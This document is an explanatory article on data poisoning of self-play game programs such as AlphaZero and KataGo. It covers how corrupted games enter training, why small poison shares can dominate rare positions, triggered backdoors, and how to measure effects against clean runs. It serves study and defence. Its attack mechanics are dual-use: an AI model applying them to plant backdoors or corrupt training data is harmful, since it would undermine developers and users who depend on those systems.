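# Data poisoning of self-play reinforcement learning: how a small share of corrupted training games changes the learned policy

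## How self-play training works and where corrupted games can enter

Self-play reinforcement learning trains a program to play a game by having it play against current or earlier copies of itself. The program begins with more or less random moves and learns from its own games which moves tend to lead to wins, without seeing examples of good play. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, starting from only the rules. It played 44 million training games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go.

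Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a program learns. A self-play program makes its own data, but the games must be stored somewhere, and in some projects volunteers' computers play them. Anyone who can alter, add or choose some of those games can change what the program learns. The evidence on how large a share of the games this takes is uneven. There are proofs, and many experiments on single programs that learn in a fixed environment, but few experiments on a complete self-play loop.

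### One training cycle

An AlphaZero-type program has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position $s$ and returns a policy and a value, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value $v$ is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. The network's adjustable parameters, $\theta$, start out random.

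Before each move the program looks ahead with a procedure that goes by the name of Monte Carlo tree search. The search follows a line of moves until it arrives at a position that it has not yet evaluated, gets a policy and a value for that position from the network, and carries the value back up the line, where it updates the running average for every move along the way. AlphaZero did this 800 times per move during training. At every fork the search has to pick which move to follow. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, who trained a chess program of this type in 2.5 days on one eight-GPU machine, gives the rule as

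$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, \sqrt{\max(1, N(s))} \cdot \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)} \right]$$

where

- $a^*$ is the move that the search follows next, and $\arg\max_a$ means "the move $a$ with the largest total";
- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that the search has found so far after move $a$ in position $s$, from the viewpoint of the player to move;
- $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network's policy gives to that move;
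- $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $N(s,a)$ the number of visits to move $a$ from there;
- $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets the weight of exploration (1.5 in Braun's run).

The second term is large for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

In a position with 400 visits, a bad move with a policy probability of 1% has an exploration term that starts at 0.3 and halves after one visit, so the search hardly looks at it. If corrupted games have pushed the probability up to 20%, the term starts at 6, which no difference in value can outweigh, and the search has to try the move. After 20 visits, the term is down to about 0.29. If the move's average value is 0.3 below that of the best move, the search mostly ignores it from then on, and it ends up with around 5% of the visits. So a corrupted policy gets a bad move examined,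 but the search will usually still reject it if the values are uncorrupted. An attacker who wants the bad move played probably has to corrupt the values as well. Silver and colleagues suggest that errors in the network's values tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions. That is plausible for scattered errors, but averaging does not remove errors that false results have pushed in one direction.

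When the search stops, the program converts the visit counts for the moves in the current position into fractions, called the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. During training, it picks its move at random according to these probabilities. It adds a little random noise to the policy at the start of each search to keep the games varied. Both sides play this way until the game ends, and the program then applies the rules to score the result $z$ as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, or +1 for a win.

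The finished game goes into the replay window, the set of recent games from which the program draws its training examples. In Braun's program, each example holds the position, its legal moves, the search probabilities and the result from the perspective of the player to move. New examples push out the oldest ones. Braun let the window grow from 600,000 towards 20 million positions, starting small so that the weak early play would drop out quickly. The Go program KataGo also uses a growing window. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives a formula for its size, which works out at roughly 17 million examples at the end of a run that produced about 160 million. A corrupted game is therefore used for training only for a limited time. In Braun's run, the average age of the positions in use never rose much above two hours.

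The program then draws batches of examples from the window and adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error between the value $v$ and the result $z$. The second is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities and the policy, which is minus the sum of $\pi_a \log p_a$ over all moves and is smallest when the policy matches the search. The last term penalises large parameters, where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters. Wu and Braun both replace the squared error with a second cross-entropy, which treats the result as a category (win, loss and, in chess, draw) but still trains the network to predict it.

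Wu points out that the policy gets a new target for every move, while the value gets only one independent, noisy result per game. Changing that one result is therefore enough to corrupt the value target for every position stored from the game. Braun's run stored about 64 positions per game and showed each to the network about four times, so a single false result would enter training about 250 times. A false result can also greatly increase the error. If the network predicts $v = 0.6$ for a game that was won, the squared error is 0.16. If the same game is recorded as a loss, the squared error is 2.56, and the gradient is four times as large and pushes $v$ in the wrong direction.

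The retrained network then plays the next games, though some programs first require it to pass a test. In AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, a new network had to win more than 55% of its games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest parameters. KataGo required at least 100 wins in 200 games, according to Wu. Such a test can catch corruption that makes the network play badly in general, but it is unlikely to catch corruption that leaves ordinary play as strong as before.

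Corrupted games can keep affecting training after they leave the replay window, because the network that learned from them generates the next batch of games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the same weakness without an attacker: the network fits targets derived from its own approximations, and early errors can corrupt the whole distribution of self-play games. Its evidence comes from two small games that a perfect solver can check, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to chess or Go.

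### Where corrupted games can enter

There are four routes into this cycle, and they give an attacker control over different things.

- Someone with access to the storage alters the records of finished games. This person can rewrite the moves, the search probabilities and the result. Shen and Xia (2020), in *AI Data poisoning attack*, did this to Go records, inserting fixed sequences of moves and choosing which side won.
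- A contributor uploads false games. In a volunteer project the contributor's own computer plays the game and writes the training data, so a dishonest contributor can in principle invent moves and results alike, subject to whatever checks the project runs.
- The attacker controls an opponent or the environment while the program is learning. With an opponent, only the opponent's moves are under the attacker's control; the learner's moves are its own, and the game really did end as the record has it. With the environment, the attacker can change the result or the reward that the learner receives.
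- The attacker starts honest games from chosen positions. Every move then comes from a real search and every result from real play. Only the choice of position is manipulated.

An attacker-controlled opponent fits self-play least well, since strict self-play has no outside players. It becomes a route when developers mix in other opponents or when the attacker controls one of the agent's copies. Self-play with language models has more entry points. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists seed datasets, human feedback, evaluation logs and the document collections that a model searches, and adds that an attacker may bias the reward without changing the dataset.

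Developers often choose the positions from which self-play games start, because the choice affects learning. KataGo's developers deliberately steered 5% of its games into an unusual opening. In Braun's run, about half of the games started from archived self-play positions with promising moves still untried, and the other half started after zero to eight random moves. An attacker who could influence such an archive could affect learning through the choice of positions, without falsifying anything.

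An accident in one of Braun's earlier runs suggests how much damage a bad selection of training data can do. To save computing time, the program left the late part of very long games out of its main training data and searched those positions only shallowly. The network therefore had little chance to learn how to finish a won game. More games reached the length limit, where the program used its own shallow estimate instead of a real result, and these poor estimates made the network even worse at finishing games. The faulty positions eventually dropped out of the replay window, but their effect on the network and its later games may have lasted. Braun calls this accident "late-game target poisoning". It is imperfect evidence about selection because unreliable results did part of the harm and the recovery followed several changes made at once.

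The effect of a corrupted game also depends on how the program samples examples from the window. Braun's sampler weighted 70% of its draws toward positions where the search had disagreed strongly with the network's policy, with a cap on how far any one position could dominate. A forged record that shows many visits to a surprising move would look like such a disagreement. It would presumably be drawn more often than an honest record, so its weight in training could exceed its share of the window.

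### What the attacker wants

The simplest aim is general weakening, where the attacker wants the program to play worse than it would have with clean data and does not care which mistakes it makes. The attacker could do this by recording random wins as losses. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the program to learn a particular policy, such as always answering a certain opening with a certain move. This behaviour is visible to anyone who plays that opening.

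A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, occurs. In Go, the trigger might be a few stones placed in a set order. Without the trigger, the program should play at full strength, which matters as much as the hidden behaviour to an attacker who wants to escape notice. Shen and Xia tested separately whether poisoning affected the program at all and whether it produced a triggered "Trojan".

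This division matches established terminology fairly closely. NIST (2023), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has separate headings for availability poisoning (roughly, general weakening), targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning.

### What a poison share counts

The poison share is the corrupted data as a fraction of all training data, and the figure means little without its unit. KataGo's public training run shows why. By spring 2026, according to the run's website, 1,376 users of KataGo had uploaded about 92.8 million training games, which came to 4.58 billion rows of training data, a row being one training position. Suppose that everything from one of the largest accounts, with 6.4 million games and 342 million rows, had been false. (There is no suggestion that it was.) The same corruption then has three different sizes:

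| Unit | Corrupted | Total | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 1 | 1,376 | 0.07% |
| Games | 6.4 million | 92.8 million | 6.9% |
| Positions | 342 million | 4.58 billion | 7.5% |

The attack can be accurately described as needing fewer than one contributor in a thousand or 7% of the data. Its shares of games and positions are similar because this account's games supplied only slightly more rows than average. The gap was larger in Braun's accident, where 27–32% of the games hit the length limit but 36–38% of the positions that entered the window carried one of the substitute results.

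A contributor's share of the games also depends on the period measured. The most active KataGo account had supplied 11% of all games since the run began in 2020, but 31% of those from the most recent week. When a network trains on a window of recent games, a contributor's share of the whole run can badly understate its share of the training data at a given moment.

### Beating a finished program is something else

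A player can also defeat a program by finding a strategy that it handles badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to amateurs. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed, so none of those games changed what it had learned. NIST classifies such attacks as evasion, not poisoning. The current edition of its taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also classifies attacks by when they happen in a system's life cycle, according to the OECD's summary. Losing to a strange strategy does not show that anyone tampered with a program's training, since honest self-play can leave such gaps. Such an attack would also be poisoning only if developers fed the lost games back into training and the attacker had played them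 to influence that training.

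## Why a small share of games can be enough

The poison share is an average over all the training data, and it can be much higher for particular positions. If an attacker puts the same rare position into every corrupted game, most of the training examples for that position may be corrupted even when only one game in a thousand is. The size of this effect follows from the loss function under idealised assumptions. The calculations in this section illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of a real program.

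### The local share

Suppose that training draws its examples uniformly from the replay window, which is how the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero. Suppose also that a position occurs at most once in a game, and that the network can fit every position separately. For one position, let

- $e$ be the poison share, as a fraction of games;
- $p$ be the fraction of corrupted games that contain the position;
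- $c$ be the fraction of clean games that contain it.

In a window of $G$ games, the position then has $G\,e\,p$ corrupted examples and $G\,(1-e)\,c$ clean ones. The local share, meaning the corrupted fraction of the examples for this position, is

$$q = \frac{e\,p}{e\,p + (1-e)\,c}$$

Leaving aside the penalty on large parameters, the value part of the loss for this position is

$$L(v) = q\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z_{\text{bad}} - v)^2\big] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z_{\text{clean}} - v)^2\big]$$

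where $z_{\text{bad}}$ and $z_{\text{clean}}$ are the recorded results of corrupted and clean games, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best-fitting value:

$$v^* = q\,\bar z_{\text{bad}} + (1-q)\,\bar z_{\text{clean}}$$

This is the average of the corrupted and clean results, weighted by the local share. The cross-entropy loss in KataGo and in Braun's program leads to the same average, because it is smallest when the predicted probability of a win equals the fraction of wins in the data. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ behaves the same way. Its cross-entropy is smallest when it equals the average search probabilities, so

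$$\mathbf{p}^* = q\,\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{bad}} + (1-q)\,\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose 0.1% of a million training games are corrupted, and each of these 1,000 games contains the same position and records a loss (−1) for the player to move. In clean games, that player averages +0.6 from the position. If the position appears in one clean game in 100,000, the training data has only about ten clean examples of it, compared with 1,000 corrupted ones.

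| Clean games that contain the position | Local share | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | +0.60 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | +0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | −0.20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | −0.98 |

Suppose clean searches give a move 1% of the visits and the forged records give it 90%. The learned probability of that move is then about 89% in the rarest of these positions and 1.1% in the most common.

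If a fraction $e$ of the training games is corrupted and the attacker can put a chosen position into all of them, then as a rule of thumb the corrupted data outweighs the clean data when that position occurs in less than a fraction $e$ of clean games. Most positions are probably that rare. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted positions in AlphaZero training games for two small board games, Connect Four and Pentago. The frequency of the $n$-th most common position fell roughly as $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. If the most common position occurs in every game, a poison share of 0.1% would outweigh the clean data for every position outside the top 1,000 at $\alpha = 1$, or outside about the top 5,600 at $\alpha = 0.8$. Chess and Go are much larger games, but earlier studies that Neumann and Gros cite found the same law in the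 openings that human players choose.

A corrupted position helps an attacker only if it comes up again. This is a small obstacle for a backdoor, because the attacker can play the trigger themselves. Shen and Xia put their trigger in the centre of the Go board, and Wu counts centre openings as unusual. Weakening the policy in general is harder, because it requires changing play in common positions. Among games that reach those positions, the corrupted share is close to the corrupted share of all training games, so corrupting 0.1% of games does almost nothing by itself.

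The local share also depends on what the attacker controls. Only an attacker who writes both sides' moves can be sure that every corrupted game reaches the chosen position. One who controls only the opponent needs the learner to make moves that lead there. If the learner does so in 1% of the attacker's games, the local share in the table's rarest position drops from 99% to 50%. An attacker who starts honest games from a chosen position gets the full local share, but the results are genuine, so the learned value should become more accurate.

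If a position never occurs in clean games, every training example of it comes from a corrupted game, however small the overall share of corrupted games is. The effect of the poisoning then depends on whether there are enough of these examples for the network to learn from. Experiments on language models have also raised the question of whether the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share.

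### Where real networks depart from the average

A real network has a limited number of parameters, which similar positions share, so it does not store a separate value for each position. Neumann and Gros compared the values learned by Connect Four networks with exact solutions of the game. The error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, even though the rare ones took a conventional solver far less time to solve. Larger networks had smaller errors. A network may therefore only partly fit a rare corrupted position, giving it a value between −0.98 and the clean +0.6.

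However, the corrupted games themselves make the position more common, raising its frequency in the example from 1 game in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Whether this is enough probably depends on how hard the pattern is to recognise. In an online discussion of KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones, Wu estimated that such rings occur in under 0.1% of ordinary games, too few for the network to learn to handle them correctly. Wu also said that starting a few tenths of a percent of games from such positions shifted the network's predictions sharply within two months. A fixed arrangement of a few stones should be easier to learn than rings of any shape.

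Shared parameters also spread the corruption to similar positions. Clean examples of those positions pull the corrupted value back towards +0.6, while the false results pull the values of the similar positions down. Wu points out that a bare win or loss doesn't show which feature of the position caused it. The network might associate a false loss with the trigger, or with anything else the corrupted games have in common. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If an attacker changed only the recorded winner, these other targets would still be correct and would work against the false result.

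Corrupted games could also do harm by taking up the network's limited capacity. In checkers and Oware, a seed-sowing game, Neumann and Gros found that certain late positions were unusually common in self-play. The largest networks predicted these positions better than medium-sized networks did, but they predicted the important early positions worse and were weaker players. A tentative explanation is that they fitted the common late positions at the expense of the early ones. If this is right, flooding the training data with unimportant positions could weaken a program even if every recorded result were correct.

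### Tree search as a partial filter

Tree search corrects some of the network's errors and magnifies others. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the fraction of visits that each move receives in AlphaZero's search is close to

$$\bar\pi(a) = \lambda_N\,\frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = c_{\text{puct}}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

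Here $P$, $Q$ and $c_{\text{puct}}$ mean the same as in Braun's search rule, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to the exponent above) makes the fractions add up to 1. The factor $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a longer search depends more on the values and less on the policy.

The formula makes it possible to compare the two kinds of corruption. Suppose there are two legal moves, one truly 0.3 better than the other, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1.5. In one case corrupted games have pushed the policy probability of the worse move up to 90%, but the values are correct. In the other the policy is sound and gives the worse move 1%, but the values wrongly put it 0.3 ahead. As a second illustration, the worse move gets the following share of the visits:

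| Visits | Corrupted policy, correct values | Correct policy, corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 52% |
| 800 | 16% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 95% |

Extra search visits repair the corrupted policy but make the corrupted value estimates more damaging. This fits *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), which states that search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough.

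The number of visits can vary within a single game. In the KataGo run that Wu describes, the program searched fully (600 to 1,200 visits) on only a quarter of its turns and used 100 to 200 visits on the rest. Only the full searches supplied policy targets. Wu notes that with few visits the search can do little more than prevent major blunders, so a corrupted policy would influence play most on the turns with short searches. Those turns affect which positions arise and who wins, even though the program does not record them for training.

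The right-hand column assumes the worst case, in which the value error stays the same however far the search looks ahead. A forged result labels every position along the forged line. Clean examples far outnumber it near the start of the game, but it makes up most of the data from the rare position onward. However, the search also tries moves that leave this line, where the values are mostly clean, and if it reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the true result. If one visit returns −0.98 and the next nine return +0.6, the average rises to +0.44. More visits can therefore correct a value error too, provided that it affects only a few positions.

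This repair works only if the search keeps visiting the move. If false results make a bad move look good, the search keeps examining it and may find the refutation, but if they make a good move look bad, the search tends to abandon it after a visit or two. A corrupted policy can have a similar effect because, as Grill and colleagues note, the search improves the policy target only for moves it has tried at least once. Corruption that hides a good move is therefore probably harder for the search to correct than corruption that promotes a bad one. KataGo partly remedies this. Once its search has tried a move in the current position, it gives that move at least $\sqrt{2PN}$ visits, which comes to four for a move with a probability $P$ of 1% in a search of $N = 800$ visits. Wu added this rule because good moves sometimes look bad until the search has gone several moves deeper.

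### Feedback between generations

Whatever part of the corruption survives the search goes into the next batch of self-play games. A simple model shows how much this could add. Let $x(t)$ be the shift in the program's play after $t$ rounds of training, on a scale from 0 (the clean baseline) to 1 (the attacker's policy, fully adopted). Let $k$ be the part of the shift that survives a round of self-play. In each round, a fraction $e$ of the data shows the attacker's policy and the rest shows what remains of the earlier shift:

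$$x(t+1) = (1-e)\,k\,x(t) + e$$

If this goes on for long enough, and $(1-e)k$ is below 1, the shift settles at

$$x_\infty = \frac{e}{1 - (1-e)\,k}$$

With $e$ = 1%, the long-run shift is about 2% at $k = 0.5$ and 9% at $k = 0.9$. At $k = 0.9$, the shift gets halfway to its limit after six rounds. At $k = 1$, self-play corrects nothing, so any steady supply of corrupted games would eventually produce a 100% shift.

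These values of $k$ are assumptions, and the model is an illustration like the others. For a single position, $e$ is the local share. Feedback adds almost nothing where that share is already 99%, but it could matter a good deal in common positions, where clean games dilute the corruption. It might therefore be the main way a small poison share causes general weakening.

Studies of repeated retraining mostly concern programs that generate images or text, and none tests the model directly, but several arrive at the same kind of formula. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that label part of their own future training data. They proved that if each round of training adds at most $\delta$ of bias and humans label a fraction $h$ of the new data, the total bias never exceeds $\delta/h$. This is the limit above with $\delta$ in place of $e$ and $1-h$ in place of $(1-e)k$.

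Their experiments show when the bound is useful. They trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures showed dogs, and let the model label 80% of the new pictures. The share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. In another task, people were labelled as female in 70% of the pictures in the data. The first model used that label in 90% of pictures, and the share reached 97% within 16 rounds. A language model that picked words at random, in proportion to their probability, stayed fairly stable. When the researchers had it search for the most probable text instead, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds and exceeded the predicted bound.

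Self-play falls somewhere between these two ways of generating text. AlphaZero samples its training moves from search probabilities that already favour the moves with the highest values. Some programs sharpen these probabilities further by raising the visit counts to a power, as in the formula in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). If there are two moves and the program squares the counts, a move with 10% of the visits gets 1.2% of the policy target, while a move with 60% gets 69%. The surviving part $k$ would then depend on the size of the shift. Small shifts would die out, and a shift past the halfway mark would grow without further help from the attacker, a tipping point that the linear model cannot produce.

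Fresh, correct information limits the build-up. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) calculated the exact long-run error for a very simple language model that retrains on a mix of true data and its own output. For large samples of constant size, the squared error settles at $1/(1-(1-\alpha)^2)$ times its initial level, where $\alpha$ is now the fraction of true data in each round. The error therefore settles at about 5 times its initial level with 10% true data and 50 times with 1%. The errors in this model come from random sampling rather than an attacker, but they build up in the same way.

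Strict self-play has no outside data. The closest substitute is the result of an honestly finished game, which can correct the program's value estimates only for positions it still reaches. If a corrupted value makes the program avoid a position, that position might go from appearing in 1 in 1,000 clean games to 1 in 100,000. With $e$ at 0.1% and every corrupted game reaching the position, the corrupted share of games that reach it then rises from 50% to 99% with no additional corrupted games. If the corruption instead attracts the program to the position, honest results accumulate there and dilute the corrupted ones.

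### A single batch and a steady supply

When an attacker adds corrupted games only once, the supply term disappears after those games leave the replay window. The remaining shift is then multiplied by $k$ each round, so at $k = 1$ it would never fade. At $k = 0.9$, a 1% shift falls to 0.35% after ten rounds, but a 50% shift takes 38 rounds to fall below 1%.

A batch of false examples makes up a larger share of the replay window if it arrives early in the run. By Wu's formula for KataGo's window, 170,000 false examples would be 7.6% of the window when the run had produced 10 million examples, but only 1% at the end of the run, when it had produced 160 million. The early batch has more influence at first, but it leaves the window sooner, and later training has more time to undo the damage. Keeping the share at 1% throughout the run would take about 1.6 million false examples.

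Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied models that retrain on a growing mixture of outside data and their own output. They proved that if the outside data have a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution, even if outside data are a small minority in every round. This corresponds to $k = 1$ in the model above. If the bias fades over time, the early errors fade too, but recovery may be very slow. When unbiased outside data make up 10% of each round, the guaranteed bound on the error can fall as slowly as $t^{-0.1}$, and halving it would then take about 1,000 times as many rounds. Their models keep all the old data, so a self-play program that discards old games should recover faster.

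Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, tested an attacker who deliberately corrupts data in every round. In each round an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, a model of user preferences selected 25,000 of them, and the generator retrained on the selection. The attacker reversed 20% of the pairwise preferences that the selection was based on. When the attacker chose which preferences to reverse, the average preference score fell round after round, until the generator mostly produced the kinds of pictures users liked least. Reversing the same number at random made the score fluctuate, and outcomes varied widely between runs. Mixing in real pictures brought the output closer to the real distribution but did not restore what users preferred. Because 20% is far larger than the shares in the examples above, the experiment is better evidence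 that well-chosen corruption builds up over rounds than that a small share is enough.

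## How a change in policy is measured against a clean baseline

Two training runs on clean data end with different policies, so a difference between one poisoned policy and one clean policy could be due to chance. A sound experiment needs several runs of each kind, with everything except the corrupted data kept the same. The poisoning had an effect if the two groups differ by more than the variation within each group can explain.

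### What to hold equal

The clean and poisoned groups should have the same network, search settings, number of training steps, learning schedule and volume of data. The experimenter should measure that volume in positions rather than games, because poisoning may change how long games last. If a poisoned program plays shorter games, the same number of games gives it fewer positions to learn from. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed number of steps rather than episodes (complete games or attempts), since otherwise some programs get far more experience than others. The experimenter should not try to equalize the content of later self-play games, because differences in that content are part of the effect being measured.

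An experiment can add corrupted games to the clean ones, which resembles an attack by a volunteer who uploads false games, or replace clean games with corrupted ones, which resembles tampering with stored records. Replacement also removes clean games, which can do harm by itself. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, generated about 13 self-play games for every batch of training examples and found that going far below 10 hindered learning. Replacing a quarter of those games would leave fewer than 10 clean ones per batch. A run that removes the same games without replacing them would show how much of the damage comes from losing clean games.

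Adding corrupted games keeps the clean data but increases the total, so the clean baseline should receive the same number of extra honest games. In a program with a fixed replay window, such as ELF OpenGo with its window of 500,000 games, the added games also push clean games out sooner. For a backdoor, the best control is probably a set of games that contain the trigger but have honest moves and results. Without this control, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the false records from the effect of the unusual positions that contain the trigger.

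### How much clean runs differ

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports repeated training runs of MiniGo, an open-source self-play Go program, with identical settings. The time needed to reach a target quality varied considerably, even between runs with the same random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices).

This variation sets the smallest effect that an experiment can detect. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference between the groups. The number of runs needed in each group is approximately

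$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

for a significance level $\alpha$ of 5% (the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect) and a power $1-\beta$ of 80% (the chance of detecting a real one). The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 and 0.84. Turned round, the smallest reliably detectable effect is about $4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per group, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

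The number of training runs needed to detect the effect of poisoning depends on how much scores vary between identical runs. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) gives results from ten identical runs of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, on several video games. In Ms. Pac-Man the standard deviation was 7% of the average score, so comparing ten clean runs with ten poisoned runs could detect a change of about 9%. In Qbert it was 81%, so the same comparison could easily miss an attack that halved the score.

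Pairing runs can reduce the noise. Each poisoned run uses the same starting parameters and random seeds as one clean run, and the experimenter analyses the difference within each pair. If results within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs half as many runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend this design, with separate seeds for the learner and its environment. In self-play the benefit probably fades as the two programs start to generate different games. The MiniGo runs suggest that even two clean programs with the same seed can diverge.

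Many test games from one trained network can't replace more training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that a language model's scores varied about twice as much between training runs as the usual error bar for its test questions implied. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) accounts for this variation in its confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values for the true effect) by randomly drawing whole training runs, then test items within each run, but cautions that the result is only approximate with three runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

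The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparing averages from five runs per task on a set of Atari games gave false positives more than half the time. They proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs. It is a poor choice for poisoning experiments because it can discard the one run in five where an attack succeeds, and such an attack matters a great deal. Patterson and colleagues give an example of a learning program that failed badly in about 5% of runs. At that rate, a set of ten runs would show no failures about 60% of the time. Experimenters should therefore show every run as well as the average.

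### Win rate and Elo

The most direct measure of general weakening is the poisoned program's win rate against a clean one. Elo converts the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, into a difference in rating points $d$:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 20-point advantage gives an expected score of 52.9%. If there are no draws, the number of games needed to distinguish this from an even match is

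$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{E(1-E)}}{E - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}400$$

at 5% significance and 80% power. The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Elo gap | Expected score | Decisive games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 98 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |

Shen and Xia's matches were ten games long, which is enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 420 points. Even a match of 2,400 games shows only that one particular network is stronger than another, and networks from clean training runs also differ in strength. If their strength has a standard deviation of 30 points, it would take about 36 runs per group to attribute a 20-point gap to poisoning.

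The games must also differ from one another. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) notes that AlphaZero plays almost the same way each time if the amount of search is fixed. In its experiments, the first 20 moves (counting both players) were therefore chosen partly at random. A fair match uses many openings and plays each one twice, with colours swapped. Both sides also need equal search. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the visits added roughly 200 Elo points, so if strength grows steadily with each doubling, 7% more visits would be enough to produce a 20-point gap. Because search can hide a corrupted policy, the match should be repeated at several visit counts, including with no search.

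A network's playing strength can swing from one saved version to the next, as it did throughout the ELF OpenGo run. Experimenters should choose which versions to test before they see the results, and preferably test several from each run.

### Why one opponent is not enough

Under the Elo model, if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. But suppose a clean program A beats a test opponent B in 70% of games, B beats the poisoned program C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Judged by results against B, the poisoned program is 294 Elo points weaker than the clean one, but judged by their direct match, it is 147 points stronger. Ratings fitted to all three matches would be equal and would wrongly predict an even score in each.

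Such cycles occur in Go. Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Elo can also fail without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. From the first two results alone, Elo would predict that A beats C in only about 57% of games.

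Comparing each network only with its predecessor is especially risky in self-play. ELF OpenGo's rating rose fairly steadily when measured this way, but Tian and colleagues found a decline when they rated each network against a balanced mixture of the others. KataGo's public run, with nearly two million rating games, uses varied opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but its website still warns of mild rating inflation because all the opponents are KataGo networks. Adding unrelated programs as opponents helps. Wu matched KataGo with versions of Leela Zero, another Go program, and chose opponents more often when the result was uncertain, since one-sided games provide little information about relative strength.

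A full table of results between clean runs, poisoned runs and outside opponents is safer than any single rating. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows how to calculate from such a table how cyclic the game is. In small games, perfect play can serve as a fixed reference. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used this reference for the board game Hex, where a conventional program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

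### Exploitability

Exploitability measures the worst case instead of typical play. For a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average result that an opponent $\pi'$ gets against $\pi$, and $v$ is the result with perfect play on both sides. If the players take each colour equally often, $v$ is zero. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an opponent that wins 97% of games then proves an exploitability of at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

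Finding the best possible opponent is infeasible in a large game, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an opponent by search and reinforcement learning in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their estimate of exploitability converges to the true value in small games, but in large games it is only a lower bound because a better opponent might exist.

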